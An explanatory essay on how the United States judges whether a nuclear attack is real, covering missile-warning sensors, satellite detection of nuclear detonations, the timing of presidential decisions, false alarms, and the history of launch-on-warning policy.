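# What Counts as Proof of a Nuclear Detonation: Automated Sensing and Human Confirmation in Attack Assessment

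## What nuclear attack assessment has to establish

Nuclear attack assessment is the judgement of whether a nuclear attack is under way or has happened, and of its size, targets and origin. A state needs this judgement before it retaliates, because it cannot recall a ballistic missile after launch. The United States relies on infrared satellites, ground radars, detonation sensors aboard GPS and other satellites, computers that combine the data, and officers who interpret the result. Russia inherited a Soviet system designed around a different sequence of decisions. Most of the public record concerns the American system.

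A commander who has to brief a president needs to know what evidence would show that an attack is real and how soon it could arrive. For a land-based missile fired from Russia, the evidence arrives in pieces over about half an hour, and the most conclusive piece usually comes near the end.

### The stages of an attack

The earliest physical evidence is heat. Harvey (2019), a former senior Pentagon official for nuclear programmes, writes in *U.S. Nuclear Command and Control for the 21st Century* that infrared satellites detect a rocket's exhaust within minutes of launch, while its engines are still burning. Such a detection shows that something very hot has probably risen from a particular place. It does not show what the rocket carries or where it is going, and sometimes it does not show whether there is a rocket at all.

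*Analysis of USSTRATCOM Strategic Instruction 534-16 “Missile Warning and NUDET Detection Operations”* (Hayes, 2026) summarises a partly redacted 2011 instruction from US Strategic Command (STRATCOM), the command responsible for US nuclear forces. The instruction describes aurora, solar glare and interference as background noise from which operators must distinguish real events. It also counts space launches and re-entering space objects as "missile events". STRATCOM can adjust the balance between catching real events and producing anomalous reports, but according to the instruction the potential for anomalous reports "can never be eliminated".

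Large early-warning radars, in places such as Alaska, Greenland and Britain, then track the missile. According to Harvey, they detect it 10 to 20 minutes after launch, when it is coasting in mid-course. A radar track shows objects moving through space on a ballistic path, and solar glare on an infrared sensor would not produce such a track. The track does not show that the objects are nuclear warheads, and some may be decoys.

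A ballistic missile coasts for most of its flight, so analysts can also use its track to predict where and when it will land. They then use location, direction and similar data to separate events that threaten US interests from those that do not, a step STRATCOM calls "discrimination". The predictions show a commander the apparent size and targets of the attack, but not whether the warheads will work or whether a government ordered the launch. Radar cannot determine whether the attack is accidental, unauthorised or deliberate, which is one of the questions Harvey expects a president to ask in a modern crisis.

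A predicted impact time does provide a test, however. In *No Launch on Warning*, Phillips, a physician who campaigned against launch on warning, points out that a false warning becomes evident when the time for the first arrivals passes and nobody has detected a detonation. Phillips's case for waiting rests on this point. The test depends on detonation sensors, and the communications that carry their reports, still working.

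Long-range missiles from Russian territory would take about 30 minutes to arrive, according to the Congressional Research Service, and missiles fired from submarines closer to US shores perhaps half that. Once a weapon explodes, sensors can report a nuclear detonation, which the military abbreviates as NUDET. A correct report establishes that a nuclear weapon has exploded and roughly where, but not that more are coming or that anyone intended the explosion as an attack. The 2011 instruction requires commanders to assess each NUDET separately, even when they have already judged earlier missile events or detonations to be real attacks.

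The stages do not always come in this order. Harvey considers the hardest Cold War case to be a low-flying cruise missile fired at Washington from a quiet submarine near the east coast, followed immediately by an attack on US land-based missiles. There would have been little or no warning, and Harvey writes that "we never adequately solved this problem". In such a case, the explosion might be the first evidence of an attack.

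How soon the attacker can be identified varies between attacks. A launch detected over a known missile field points strongly to the state that owns the field. Identification is harder when a missile comes from the open ocean or when no sensor detects the weapon before it explodes.

### How much time the stages leave

In *Reframing the Nuclear De-alerting Debate*, Brown and Lewis calculate how long the United States would have to respond to a Russian missile attack. US crews need about two minutes to launch land-based missiles and twelve to launch submarine missiles. With a Russian flight time of just under thirty minutes, that leaves at most 28 or 18 minutes, respectively, to detect and characterise the attack, brief the president and decide. They cite an estimate of at most twelve minutes for the president's own decision, while the Congressional Research Service reports that some analysts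 put it below ten. Phillips allows at most twenty, but that figure includes the commanders' conference as well as the president's decision, so the estimates conflict less than they seem to.

On Harvey's figures, radar confirmation comes 10 to 20 minutes into a thirty-minute flight. That leaves 10 to 20 minutes before impact, and launching the land-based missiles takes two of them. Waiting for this second kind of sensor uses between a third and two-thirds of the flight. If a submarine missile arrives in fifteen minutes, the whole process would have to be finished about thirteen minutes after the enemy fired to leave time for the launch.

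### Dual phenomenology

The United States accepts that cost because its planners follow a principle they call dual phenomenology. Before they treat a warning as credible, they look for agreement between two sensors that work on different physical principles, in practice infrared satellites and radar. The reasoning is that sunlight that fools an infrared detector should not affect a radar, and a radar malfunction should not produce a heat signature, so the two errors should rarely occur together. *Nuclear Weapons Employment Policy, Planning and NC3*, a chapter of the U.S. Department of Defense's handbook on nuclear matters, describes such pairs of sources as the way to get "the highest possible assessment credibility".

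Two details in Hayes's account qualify this. STRATCOM rates each sensor system by how much of a threat area it covers, and a system earns the top rating, green, at 75 per cent, so a green system can still leave a quarter of the area uncovered. Detonation sensors get their own coverage rating, but STRATCOM calculates its readiness to provide dual phenomenology from the infrared and radar ratings alone. Infrared and radar together confirm that missiles are in flight, while whether a nuclear weapon has exploded is reported through a separate channel.

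Geography also limits who can use the principle. Podvig (2025) explains in *Soviet and Russian false alarms and nuclear weapons incidents* that the Soviet Union had no forward-deployed radars comparable to the American ones in Greenland and Britain. Its satellites could independently confirm an attack but could not give its leaders more time to decide.

Even within the US system, the standard of proof depends on how the warning will be used. For strategic warning, which could lead to a presidential decision on nuclear weapons, STRATCOM demands "unambiguous" reports. For shorter-range missiles aimed at forces overseas, commanders have adopted "assured" warning, which puts speed ahead of certainty and openly accepts more false reports. A false alarm may send troops to shelter unnecessarily. Both kinds of warning use the same infrared satellites, and Hayes worries that an error in the fast system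 could carry over into the strategic one. Hayes also doubts that procedures should be designed around unambiguous information, because information is usually degraded in practice. That seems right, and it makes how to handle ambiguous evidence a more pressing question than the official terms suggest.

### Who assesses, who advises and who decides

Confirmation of an attack could come from a sensor, from a computer that combines several sensors' reports (data fusion), or from a person. The US system uses all of them in sequence. The Pentagon handbook lists four steps:

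- Surveillance: sensors around the world detect and report events.
- Correlation: analysts and computers combine those reports with intelligence.
- Warning: staff use automated displays, and voice conferences with the sensor sites, to check that the information is valid.
- Assessment: a commander evaluates the likelihood that an attack is in progress.

Computers process sensor data before a commander sees it. Hayes describes how each sensor report travels by a fast route and by a slower one that is more likely to survive an attack. The computer at the correlation centre has to delete the second copy, or one event could look like two. Detonation reports go through a similar stage in a ground system called the Integrated Correlation and Display System (ICADS).

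This intermediate layer is likely to grow. Saltini, Mishra and Reiner (2025), in *Nuclear Command, Control & Communications (NC3)*, expect artificial intelligence to take on more of the fusion work to cut false positives and confirm threats faster. They cite General Anthony Cotton, then STRATCOM's commander, who told the Senate in 2025 that AI was central to modernising data collection and processing, and that human judgement would remain the final authority on nuclear use. Dumbacher, in *Who Can Start a Nuclear War?*, confirms that US policy reserves the decision for humans, and sees the main danger in inaccurate information entering the system further down. That policy does not determine how much of the evidence a machine sorts or discards before the decision reaches a human.

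The commander of NORAD, the joint US-Canadian aerospace defence command, is responsible for attack assessment for North America. The handbook describes this assessment as combining sensor information with the commander's judgement of whether that information is valid, so under official doctrine a person's judgement is already part of the evidence. STRATCOM's commander validates missile warnings for areas outside North America, and takes over the assessment of missile events and nuclear detonations if the responsible regional command cannot do it. The president, the secretary of defense and the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff receive the assessment in an emergency conference.

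Military leaders advise the president, who alone decides whether to launch. The Federation of American Scientists' *All the King's Weapons* traces this "sole authority" to a 1948 National Security Council paper. According to the Congressional Research Service, the president needs nobody's agreement to order a launch. General Mark Milley, as chairman of the Joint Chiefs, said the chairman was in the "chain of communication" but not in the chain of command. The president can also wait for more information.

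### Launch on warning, launch under attack, launch after detonation

Launch on warning means retaliating after sensors have detected missiles but before any has detonated. Launch after detonation means retaliating only once sensors have detected a nuclear explosion. Its advocates sometimes call it RLOAD, for "Retaliatory Launch Only After Detonation".

A third term, launch under attack, causes most of the confusion because it sounds as if bombs have already gone off. The U.S. Department of Defense (2007), in the Joint Chiefs' dictionary of military terms, defined it as the president's execution of the nuclear war plan after tactical warning of an attack on the United States "and prior to first impact". Tactical warning is notice, usually from satellites or radars, that an attack has begun. Before impact, missile warning is the only evidence available, so launch under attack, as defined here,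 means the same thing as launch on warning. Phillips found nearly the same wording in a definition from the late 1970s, and complains that military spokespeople have at times denied having a launch on warning policy by saying that the policy was launch under attack.

Some people distinguish the terms differently, using "launch on warning" for a launch based on data from one sensor system and "launch under attack" for a launch after a second system has confirmed the attack. Phillips thinks this distinction is too uncertain to rely on, because a commander who lost contact with one system would be under great pressure to act on the other. The dictionary definition does not support the distinction either, because it does not mention the number of sensors.

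The term also means different things in the United States and Russia. Phillips and Starr, in *Let's go No-LOW*, treat the two American terms as exact equivalents, but note that Russian military experts commonly understand launch under attack as retaliation after confirmed nuclear detonations. They cite a 2003 book on nuclear command by Valery Yarynich. Podvig's account of Soviet procedure helps explain the Russian reading. After an alarm, the leadership could issue a "preliminary command", which made a launch physically possible without ordering one. The General Staff would then wait for confirmation, normally the detection of nuclear explosions on Soviet territory, and only then could the leadership order a launch. In the 1980s the Soviet Union prepared its forces to fire during an attack, which Podvig calls "launch from under attack", but the order still depended on detonations. American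 and Russian officers could therefore use almost the same phrase, the Americans for a decision made before the first explosion and the Russians for one made after it.

Current Russian practice is less certain. Doctrine published in 2020 allows nuclear use on "reliable data" about a ballistic missile launch against Russia or its allies, and the 2024 version extends this to a massive launch of air and space weapons. Podvig accepts that the doctrine permits launch on warning but suspects the basic procedures have not changed.

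In a longer Ploughshares working paper, Phillips distinguishes the capacity to launch on warning from the option and the policy of doing so. A state has the capacity if its forces can fire in time. It has the option if its leader may choose to fire, and the policy if standard procedure would have the leader actively consider a launch and probably order one. Phillips argues that outsiders must assume a state with the capacity also has the policy, or at least the option. That assumption may be prudent for an adversary, but it goes too far as a description of the United States. Dumbacher notes that nothing requires a president to launch on warning, and that a president may instead "ride out" an attack and respond with the surviving forces. Dumbacher also describes a proposal called "decide under attack", in which the president would decide during the attack to retaliate but order the military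 to delay the launch until a set time.

### Where the positions part

Analysts disagree about when a president should be able to launch and about who or what should certify the evidence of an attack. Some hold that missile warning is enough to act on, because waiting could mean losing the land-based missiles and the ability to command the remaining nuclear forces. Others would allow no launch until sensors have detected a nuclear detonation, because a false missile warning is not followed by one.

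Some would rely on automatic detection to certify a detonation, because it is fast and might still work after an attack had killed or cut off the people in charge. Others insist that a person confirm automatic detections, because people can weigh context that no sensor measures. Certification is a separate question from timing, since a state could wait for a detonation before responding and still rely on a computer to certify that one had occurred.

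Much of the disagreement is about facts. The two sides differ over how often each kind of sensor gives a false signal, whether sources that look separate can fail together, and whether computers that combine reports remove errors or add their own. They also differ over what a state loses by waiting, and how much remains to be proved about who caused an explosion and why after it has been confirmed.

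## How sensors recognise a nuclear explosion

Any policy that waits for a detonation depends on sensors that can tell a nuclear explosion from lightning, sunlight and satellite faults. The most distinctive signal of an explosion in the atmosphere is the double flash, a pulse of light with two peaks. Satellites also carry sensors for the radio pulse from an explosion and, to detect explosions in space, sensors for X-rays, gamma rays and neutrons. All of these signals except the neutrons travel at the speed of light and reach a GPS satellite in less than a tenth of a second.

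### Why the flash has two peaks

*Light Flash Produced by an Atmospheric Nuclear Explosion* (Barasch, 1979), a review from the Los Alamos weapons laboratory, describes the light from a 19-kiloton test in Nevada on 1 May 1952. Within a microsecond, the bomb's energy heats its materials to about ten million degrees. They give off X-rays and extreme ultraviolet light, which the surrounding air absorbs within a few metres. That air heats to about a million degrees, reaches a pressure of several thousand atmospheres and expands. A shock wave, a thin shell of highly compressed air, forms at its surface.

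The shell glows intensely, but visible light cannot pass through it, so it hides the gas inside. The light output is the shell's brightness multiplied by its area. At first the area grows faster than the brightness falls, so the output rises. In the Nevada test it peaked after about 300 microseconds, when the fireball was roughly 50 metres wide. The shell then swept up more cold air and dimmed. The output reached a minimum after 12 milliseconds, when the fireball was 200 metres wide.

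The second peak comes from the hot gas inside. As the shock expands, its pressure falls and it turns transparent (Bethe, *Theory of the Fireball*, 1964), so light from the interior begins to escape. In Nevada the output peaked again after about 130 milliseconds and faded as the interior cooled. The two peaks were similar in brightness, but the second pulse lasted about a hundred times as long and carried about 99 per cent of the radiated energy. Together, the two pulses radiated about a quarter of the bomb's yield.

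The bomb's design hardly affects this pattern. The fireball soon engulfs so much air that its later growth depends almost entirely on the yield. A sensor designed around old American tests should therefore recognise the explosion of a foreign weapon that no American has examined.

Larger explosions go through the same stages more slowly. Delmastro and Spriggs (2018), in *Light Output and Thermal Blast Analysis of Nuclear Fireballs*, re-analysed films of American tests at the Livermore weapons laboratory. They quote an older approximation for the time of the second peak at low altitude:

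t = 0.0417 × Y^0.44

Here t is in seconds and Y is the yield in kilotons. The second peak comes after about 0.04 seconds for one kiloton, 0.3 seconds for 100 kilotons and 0.9 seconds for a megaton. For the Nevada test the formula gives 0.15 seconds, but Barasch reports 0.13. Calculating the yield from 0.13 seconds gives 13 kilotons instead of 19, so a modest error in timing becomes a larger error in yield. Barasch considers the time of the minimum a more accurate guide.

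Even for a megaton weapon, the light signal reaches its second peak in only about a second. The delay in waiting for a detonation comes from the missile's flight and from what people and computers then do with the signal.

### How a bhangmeter tests for the flash

A bhangmeter is a light sensor designed to recognise the double flash. Higbie and Blocker describe the version on GPS satellites in *Detecting Nuclear Detonations with GPS*. This sensor measures the total brightness of the visible face of the Earth, without forming an image. A fully sunlit Earth can be more than 10,000 times as bright as some nuclear explosions, so the electronics suppress any light that changes slowly. When a fast flash exceeds a preset level and has other features of a nuclear signal, the instrument triggers and records how the brightness changes over time.

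Barasch argues that nothing else on Earth could produce such a record. A one-kiloton explosion radiates about a trillion joules in half a second, with a peak power of about four trillion watts. Barasch knew of light sources that matched either the power or the duration, but none that matched both. The closest natural match would be a hypothetical combination of an ordinary lightning stroke followed by an unusually long "superbolt", the most energetic kind of lightning, but its peak power would be about 400 times too small.

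This argument is strong for sources on the ground or in the atmosphere, but weaker for anything close to the satellite, because a bhangmeter measures the light that reaches it and cannot directly measure how much the source gave off. By the inverse-square law, a one-watt light ten metres from the sensor would look about as bright as the peak of a one-kiloton explosion 20,000 kilometres away. Scientists suggested that sunlight glinting off nearby debris might explain the flash that a Vela satellite recorded in 1979.

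Some real explosions may also lack a clear double flash. In Delmastro and Spriggs's simulations of a one-kiloton explosion, the two pulses merged into one when the air density fell to about 0.4 per cent of its sea-level value. Barasch puts the limit of the double flash at an altitude of about 30 kilometres. Film of a very small test, the 0.38-kiloton Ray, showed one distinct pulse followed by a small bump, which did not match the simulation. Delmastro and Spriggs treat this result as preliminary, but if it is correct, Barasch's statement that every atmospheric explosion below 30 kilometres has two distinct peaks is too strong. Strategic warheads are hundreds of times more powerful than Ray, so the exception matters more for a crude terrorist device or a warhead that mostly fails.

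### The radio pulse and the radiation

Radiation from the bomb knocks electrons out of air molecules, and the Earth's magnetic field bends their paths. The electrons give off an intense burst of radio waves, the electromagnetic pulse (EMP). GPS satellites carry a special antenna to detect it.

X-rays are useful mainly for detecting explosions above most of the atmosphere. *Descriptions of Nuclear Explosions*, a chapter of the standard US handbook on weapon effects, explains that below about 100,000 feet (30 kilometres), the air absorbs them within yards of the bomb. The X-rays therefore do not reach satellites, but the absorbed energy creates the fireball, which produces the double flash. In space there is no air to form a fireball, and the X-rays travel freely in a burst lasting less than a microsecond. The explosion's yield can be calculated from their intensity and the distance to the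 explosion.

Gamma rays and neutrons are also easiest to detect when the explosion is at high altitude or in space. According to Los Alamos National Laboratory's *Cosmic custodians* (2022), some instruments detect both the prompt gamma rays from the explosion and the delayed ones from radioactive decay. The delayed rays provide a second check on an event that an X-ray sensor would register only once.

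| Where the weapon explodes | Light | Radio pulse | X-rays, gamma rays and neutrons |
|---|---|---|---|
| At ground level | Double flash, with the first peak much higher | Yes | Air absorbs the X-rays and weakens the rest |
| In the air, below about 30 km | Double flash, with peaks of similar height | Yes | Air absorbs the X-rays and weakens the rest |
| In the thin air above about 30 km | The two pulses merge into one | Yes | More reach the satellites as the air thins |
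| In space | No fireball and no double flash | Only if radiation reaches the atmosphere | Reach the satellites directly and provide the main evidence |

According to Higbie and Blocker, the reason for carrying several kinds of sensor is that a natural event that resembles one signature of a nuclear explosion is less likely to resemble the others. Dual phenomenology in missile warning rests on the same reasoning. The protection is incomplete because lightning gives off both light and radio waves.

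### Evidence that arrives too late

Other methods detect the explosion's effects on the ground, the sea and the air. *Sensor Network Detects Nuclear Blasts Worldwide* (Pellerin, 2011) describes the wider US network for monitoring test-ban treaties, which then had about 40 seismic stations and five underwater listening stations. Some of the seismic stations also had infrasound sensors, which detect very low-frequency sound. Infrasound was the main way to detect atmospheric explosions in the 1960s, until satellites provided a much better method.

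Seismic waves, sound and radioactive debris from a nuclear explosion travel slowly. A seismic wave takes about eight minutes to cover 5,000 kilometres, and sound takes about fifty minutes to cover 1,000. Debris takes longer still. Weather forecasters predict where the wind will carry it, an aircraft collects samples once the debris reaches international airspace, and a laboratory tests them. In 1949, an aircraft flying between Alaska and Japan found debris from the first Soviet test. The samples contain products of the nuclear reaction, so they are better evidence that an explosion was nuclear than a seismic record, which can look just like that of an earthquake.

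Debris arrives far too late to help a president deciding during a thirty-minute missile flight, and seismic or infrasound data could help only if a station was close. The Bomb Alarm System of the 1960s was an exception among ground-based methods because its sensors stood near likely targets and detected the flash. Quick confirmation today depends mostly on satellites.

### From Vela to GPS

The United States began putting detonation sensors in orbit to check compliance with the Limited Test Ban Treaty of August 1963, which banned nuclear tests in the atmosphere, under water and in space. The first of twelve Vela satellites was launched on 17 October that year. Los Alamos scientist Brian Dougherty calls Vela the "kitchen sink" satellite because it carried neutron, gamma-ray, particle, optical and radio sensors.

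In the 1970s the laboratories added successors of these sensors to Defense Support Program satellites, which also carried infrared sensors for detecting missile launches. Detonation sensors first flew on GPS satellites in April 1980. These satellites and their ground stations became the US Nuclear Detonation Detection System (USNDS).

The system now has three families of sensors, according to HigherGov, a website that tracks US government contracts and budgets. One flies on the remaining Defense Support Program satellites. Another, the Global Burst Detector, flies on GPS satellites about 20,200 kilometres up and combines optical, radio, X-ray and particle sensors. The Space and Atmospheric Burst Reporting System (SABRS) flies in geosynchronous orbit, where a satellite keeps pace with the Earth's rotation, and specialises in detecting explosions at high altitude and in space.

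GPS satellites suit this work because there are about thirty of them, spread around the Earth, with synchronised atomic clocks. Ground computers can locate an explosion by comparing the times at which several satellites record its signal. This reverses the method a GPS receiver uses to find its own position, which is to compare signals from several satellites at known places.

Suppose one satellite is 20,200 kilometres from the explosion and another is 23,000 kilometres away. The flash reaches the nearer satellite after 67.4 milliseconds and the farther one after 76.7. The computers have no record of when the bomb exploded, but the 9.3 milliseconds between the two arrivals show that the explosion was 2,800 kilometres closer to one satellite than to the other. This places it somewhere on a particular curved surface. Each additional satellite supplies another surface. Four satellites are enough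 to solve for the four unknowns, which are the explosion's three coordinates and its time.

Light travels about 3 kilometres in 10 microseconds, so a timing error of that size makes the path difference wrong by the same distance. The resulting error in the explosion's estimated location depends on where the satellites are. Ten microseconds is a thirtieth of the time the Nevada flash took to reach its first peak, so the computers have to match the same point on the light curve in every satellite's record.

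The same calculation can help expose a false signal. Four satellites provide just enough measurements to calculate a location, so even unrelated triggers may yield one, though perhaps an absurd one. A fifth satellite provides a check because its arrival time must fit the location calculated from the other four.

### The current satellites and their replacements

The last of eight IIIA-series detectors, which fly on GPS III satellites, went into orbit on 30 May 2025, according to Sandia National Laboratories' *Space-based nuclear detonation detection mission endures*. Sandia, a US weapons laboratory, builds the detectors with Los Alamos. The U.S. Space Force launched two more GPS III satellites in January and April 2026. Those two apparently carry no IIIA detector, since Sandia had already described the May 2025 one as the last.

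The next series, called IIIF, took the laboratories twelve years to design and qualify. Its main new component is an imaging sensor with about a million pixels that takes tens of thousands of frames per second. Sandia expects the sensor to separate real signals from false ones more reliably. A conventional bhangmeter adds up the light from the whole Earth, but an image can show that a glint and a flash came from different places. At 10,000 frames per second, the sensor would take about three frames before the first peak of a flash like the one in Nevada and more than a hundred before the minimum.

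Detector deliveries are ahead of satellite launches. The National Nuclear Security Administration, which oversees the weapons laboratories, delivered the fifth detector in July 2026 (NNSA, 2026). Space Force leaders have told Congress that the first GPS IIIF satellite will launch in May 2027 (Defense One, 2026).

That date looks doubtful. GAO's *Weapon Systems Annual Assessment* (2026), from the audit office of the US Congress, reports that the Space Force terminated its troubled new GPS ground control system in April 2026 and will upgrade the existing one instead. Space Force officials told GAO that ground control would be ready to support the launch and operation of IIIF satellites by 2028–29. Unless the Space Force finds an interim arrangement, the new detectors could remain on the ground for a year or two.

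The stations that process detonation data are changing too. Cooper (2023) reported that the military planned to deploy a new USNDS ground system in 2028. In April 2025 Space Systems Command, the Space Force's procurement arm, accepted new mobile stations that process both missile-warning and detonation data. They should be harder to destroy than fixed sites, but they process two supposedly separate kinds of evidence in the same vehicles.

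### What else can trigger the sensors

Most signals that reach these sensors have nothing to do with nuclear weapons. The main natural sources of false signals are:

- Lightning, which strikes somewhere in the world more than once a second.
- Sunlight glinting off water.
- High-energy particles that strike a detector or its electronics. GPS satellites pass through the outer Van Allen belt, a region of trapped radiation around the Earth.
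- Solar storms.
- Meteors in the atmosphere, and tiny ones that hit the satellite itself.

Sandia National Laboratories' *Sandia sends sensors into space to detect nuclear blasts globally* also lists mobile phones as an artificial source of radio noise. In the 1990s, designers fitted three of the 24 GPS satellites with a continuous radiation monitor instead of an X-ray sensor to help interpret the particle background.

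No single check removes all of these. A particle or a tiny meteor usually affects one satellite, so requiring detection by several satellites should eliminate it. That requirement does much less against lightning, which several satellites can detect at once from a real point on Earth, so the shape and strength of the signal have to rule it out. A solar storm can disturb many satellites together, but the timing of the disturbances should not match that of a flash from a single point.

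### One signal through ICADS

The bhangmeter first filters flashes in orbit, rejecting those that lack the features of a nuclear signal. The satellite sends the rest to the ground, where the ICADS computers process them. The version of ICADS that Sandia delivered shortly before 2009 had more than a million lines of custom software, according to *Global nuclear detonation detection system keeps watch on the world 24/7/365* in Sandia Lab News.

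If several satellites report a flash over Montana, ICADS combines their reports and lets an operator compare the signals with hundreds of stored event profiles. The operator looks for a waveform characteristic of a nuclear explosion and for confirmation from detectors on multiple satellites. The voting rule sets how many satellites must agree. Requiring more of them reduces false reports but makes it more likely that a real explosion will be missed.

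If the signal passes both tests, the operator refers it up the national command structure. If not, the operator may classify it as lightning or a sensor fault. Sandia Lab News describes these as "snap decisions" that could start a diplomatic crisis or cause an embarrassing false alarm. It also explains that ICADS analyses the data before any operator sees them, because combining readings from dozens of sensors by hand would take far too long.

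Sandia and Los Alamos describe the division of labour between operators and computers differently. Sandia says operators make the decisions and ICADS simplifies them. Los Alamos says computing systems "assisted by human operators" search the data for signs of an explosion, and the operators then report what they find. Both descriptions could fit the same control room. In either case, an operator can reject an event that the machines have flagged, but has much less chance of recovering a real one that a satellite or the software has already discarded.

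Another weakness of the stored profiles is that nobody has set off a nuclear weapon above ground for decades, so the sensors constantly record lightning but have no new nuclear explosions to record. Engineers test parts of the system by firing a ruby laser at the satellites from Sandia and sending radio pulses from a Los Alamos antenna. For the explosions themselves, scientists rely on old test data and computer simulations. The mismatch between simulation and film in the Ray test shows that the simulations can be wrong, at least for very small yields.

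Staff call signals that match no stored profile "zoo events", and experts at the weapons laboratories give the Air Force second opinions on them. A large attack might well produce zoo events, for example if several warheads exploded almost together and their flashes overlapped in a sensor that measures only total brightness. Expert review suits treaty monitoring, where a government can usually wait for an answer, but an officer briefing a president during a missile attack might have to report the signal before the experts had explained it.

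## The case for deciding on missile warning, before any detonation

By the time a satellite detects the first double flash, the weapon has already destroyed its target. People who want a president to be able to decide earlier worry that the first explosions could destroy the means to retaliate. They also think an enemy who knew the United States would wait might be more willing to attack.

### The argument for not waiting

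US land-based missiles sit in silos at known locations. An enemy with enough accurate warheads could target every silo, along with bomber bases, submarine ports and command posts. A president who waited for proof of a detonation might have far fewer weapons left, or no working link to the crews who fire them.

Jerome Wiesner, an MIT professor who advised President Eisenhower, said in a 1959 briefing that sensors that detected a Soviet launch could give the United States time to ready its own missiles "so that they can be fired before they are destroyed". The National Security Archive (2019), which collects declassified US records, quotes the briefing in its history of launch on warning.

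In 1970 Harold Brown, later President Carter's secretary of defense, added an argument about deterrence. He wrote that an ability to launch on "unambiguous" warning would make a Soviet attack on the missile silos "a relatively risky and unattractive" proposition, because the attacker might hit empty ones. This deterrent requires only that the enemy think a launch is possible, even if the president does not intend one. For this reason, Henry Kissinger and senior Pentagon officials at a 1975 National Security Council meeting wanted to keep Moscow uncertain about whether the United States would launch on warning.

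Chambers, Warden and colleagues (2019), in *Presidential Decision Time Regarding Nuclear Weapons Employment*, give the fullest modern version. Congress had asked for a study of ways to give the president more time, and the Institute for Defense Analyses, a federally funded research centre, carried it out. They list three situations in which the United States would benefit from being able to use nuclear weapons quickly:

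- An enemy has already used nuclear weapons, probably in a regional war, and the United States wants to deter further strikes.
- The United States wants to destroy enemy nuclear weapons before the enemy can use them.
- An attack is about to destroy US forces or disable the command system.

Someone who requires a confirmed detonation could still accept a quick response in the regional case, because a weapon has already exploded and the president would have hours or days. Striking enemy weapons before any have exploded is pre-emption, which raises other questions. The dispute over missile warning is therefore mostly about an attack on US forces or command, where the president might have only minutes. Chambers and colleagues advise keeping the option to decide on warning, because without it the country could be worse off in an extreme case and its adversaries would know that.

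The Pentagon's *2018 Nuclear Posture Review* claims that keeping forces ready for prompt launch "maximizes decision time". A president whose crews can fire within two minutes can keep gathering evidence until shortly before impact. If crews need hours, the president has to start preparations on much thinner evidence, and the enemy may see the preparations. The review similarly objects that taking land-based missiles off alert would force the United States to rush them back to readiness in a crisis. This is a decent argument for being able to launch quickly, but it doesn't show that a president should launch before a detonation.

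### Why supporters trust two kinds of sensor

In the early 1970s Frank Perez, an intelligence official at the State Department, argued that new systems would soon provide the "unambiguous warning" that Brown had in mind. He expected infrared satellites to detect a mass launch, and a large radar, the Perimeter Acquisition Radar, to then give "absolute certainty" about the attack's size, origin and direction. The Archive's editors consider Perez too optimistic about how quickly such systems could provide usable information. The radar's primary mission was still to warn of missile attack and characterise it in the 2011 STRATCOM instruction that Hayes summarises.

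Analysts at the aerospace company McDonnell Douglas went further, calling the chance of a false alarm from any one warning system "negligible" and the chance of matching false alarms from two systems that measure different phenomena "infinitesimal".

A rough calculation shows where that confidence comes from. Early in the Nixon administration, the White House analyst Lawrence Lynn reported that the new satellite might give one false alarm a year. Suppose that the radars give one a week and that staff need ten minutes to clear up each alarm. A radar alarm then overlaps a satellite alarm if it starts within ten minutes before or after it, which is a 20-minute window in a year of 525,600 minutes. The expected number of overlaps is 1 × 52 × 20 / 525,600, or about 0.002 a year, which is about one every 500 years. The two alarms would also have to match on where the missiles came from and where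 they were going.

The result depends almost entirely on the alarms being independent. If one in a hundred satellite false alarms came from a fault that also produced a false radar report, both systems would raise false alarms at the same time about once a century, five times as often as by chance.

Supporters also argue that the scale of an attack would make the warning more credible. An attack that could destroy the silo force would involve hundreds of warheads, and a stray reflection or a patch of sunlight is unlikely to look like hundreds of missiles on plausible trajectories. But a computer running a simulated attack can produce that picture, as happened at NORAD in November 1979.

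### How often warnings have been false

In Lynn's figures, over-the-horizon radar, which bounces signals off the upper atmosphere, did much worse than the satellite: half of its initial warnings were false. For the warning network as a whole, *Let's go No-LOW*, by Phillips and Starr, cites a count by the Center for Defense Information, a Washington research group, of 20,784 false indications of missile attack on the United States from 1977 through 1984, about seven a day. More than 5 per cent of these, over a thousand, were serious enough to need a second look, an average of two to three a week.

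Hardly any went further. False warnings in those eight years are known to have set off alert measures on three dates, one in 1979 and two in 1980, according to the National Security Archive's *False Warnings of Soviet Missile Attacks during 1979-80* (2012). The 1979 warning reached Zbigniew Brzezinski, Carter's national security adviser, who learned it was false about a minute before he planned to call the president. Bruce Blair, a former Minuteman launch officer who became a leading critic of the posture, wrote that warning failures continued after 1980 but did not trigger alerts.

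Supporters can fairly say that the filter worked. In the 1979 and 1980 cases, officers stood down because the satellites and radars themselves showed no missiles. But eight years is a short time in which to test for an event that should almost never happen. If false warnings reached the president once every five years on average, there would be a 20 per cent chance of seeing none in eight years. All those years were also peaceful, and officers might treat the same signal differently during a confrontation with Moscow.

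Secretary of Defense Brown had supported putting launch under attack into the war plan. But after the 1980 false alarms, he told Carter to be prepared for an unrelated malfunction to produce another one, and to rely on the "human element" of the warning system.

### How launch under attack entered the war plan

US planners saw the main objection to launching on warning before they had the means to do it. In 1960, before the first Minuteman missile was in its silo, the National Security Council's Planning Board set out the case for waiting for a detonation. The board expected a new radar network to give about fifteen minutes' notice of a missile attack. *Launch on Warning* (Burr, 2001) quotes its doubt that doctrine would permit the launch of "irrecallable" missiles on the basis of a warning system alone. Bombers did not raise the same problem, because commanders could call them back. The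 board wanted a "reliable bomb alarm system" to report actual hits.

Robert McNamara, secretary of defense under Presidents Kennedy and Johnson, seems to have taken both sides on launching on warning. In 1961 he assured a senator that fifteen minutes was enough to assess a warning, hold a conference, send an order and launch the alert bombers and some Atlas missiles. Burr doubts this, since crews had to fuel an Atlas before firing it. Yet a witness remembered him furiously telling an Air Force general that the United States would "never launch on warning", even if it had to build 10,000 Minuteman missiles instead.

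Better technology then made the idea practical. Minuteman used solid fuel, and in October 1962 the secretary of the Air Force told Kennedy that, once on normal alert, the first twenty missiles could be launched in thirty seconds. In the early 1970s the Defense Support Program satellites increased the warning time for a Soviet land-based attack from about 15 minutes to between 25 and 30. Blair, who served in a Minuteman crew from 1972 to 1974, recalled practising launch on warning "a hundred times".

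Many officials still disliked the idea of launching on warning. In 1968 Strategic Air Command, which ran the bombers and land-based missiles, considered "fire on warning" as an answer to a "pindown" attack, in which submarine missiles explode above the silos to keep Minuteman missiles from launching. Its planners called it the best military answer but "politically unacceptable". Paul Nitze, a veteran official and no dove, thought launch on warning would be "inexcusably dangerous" in an intense crisis, though he conceded that vulnerable silos might force the United States into it. A Pentagon review panel warned in 1970 that a president might not feel sure an attack was in progress without confirmation of nuclear detonations.

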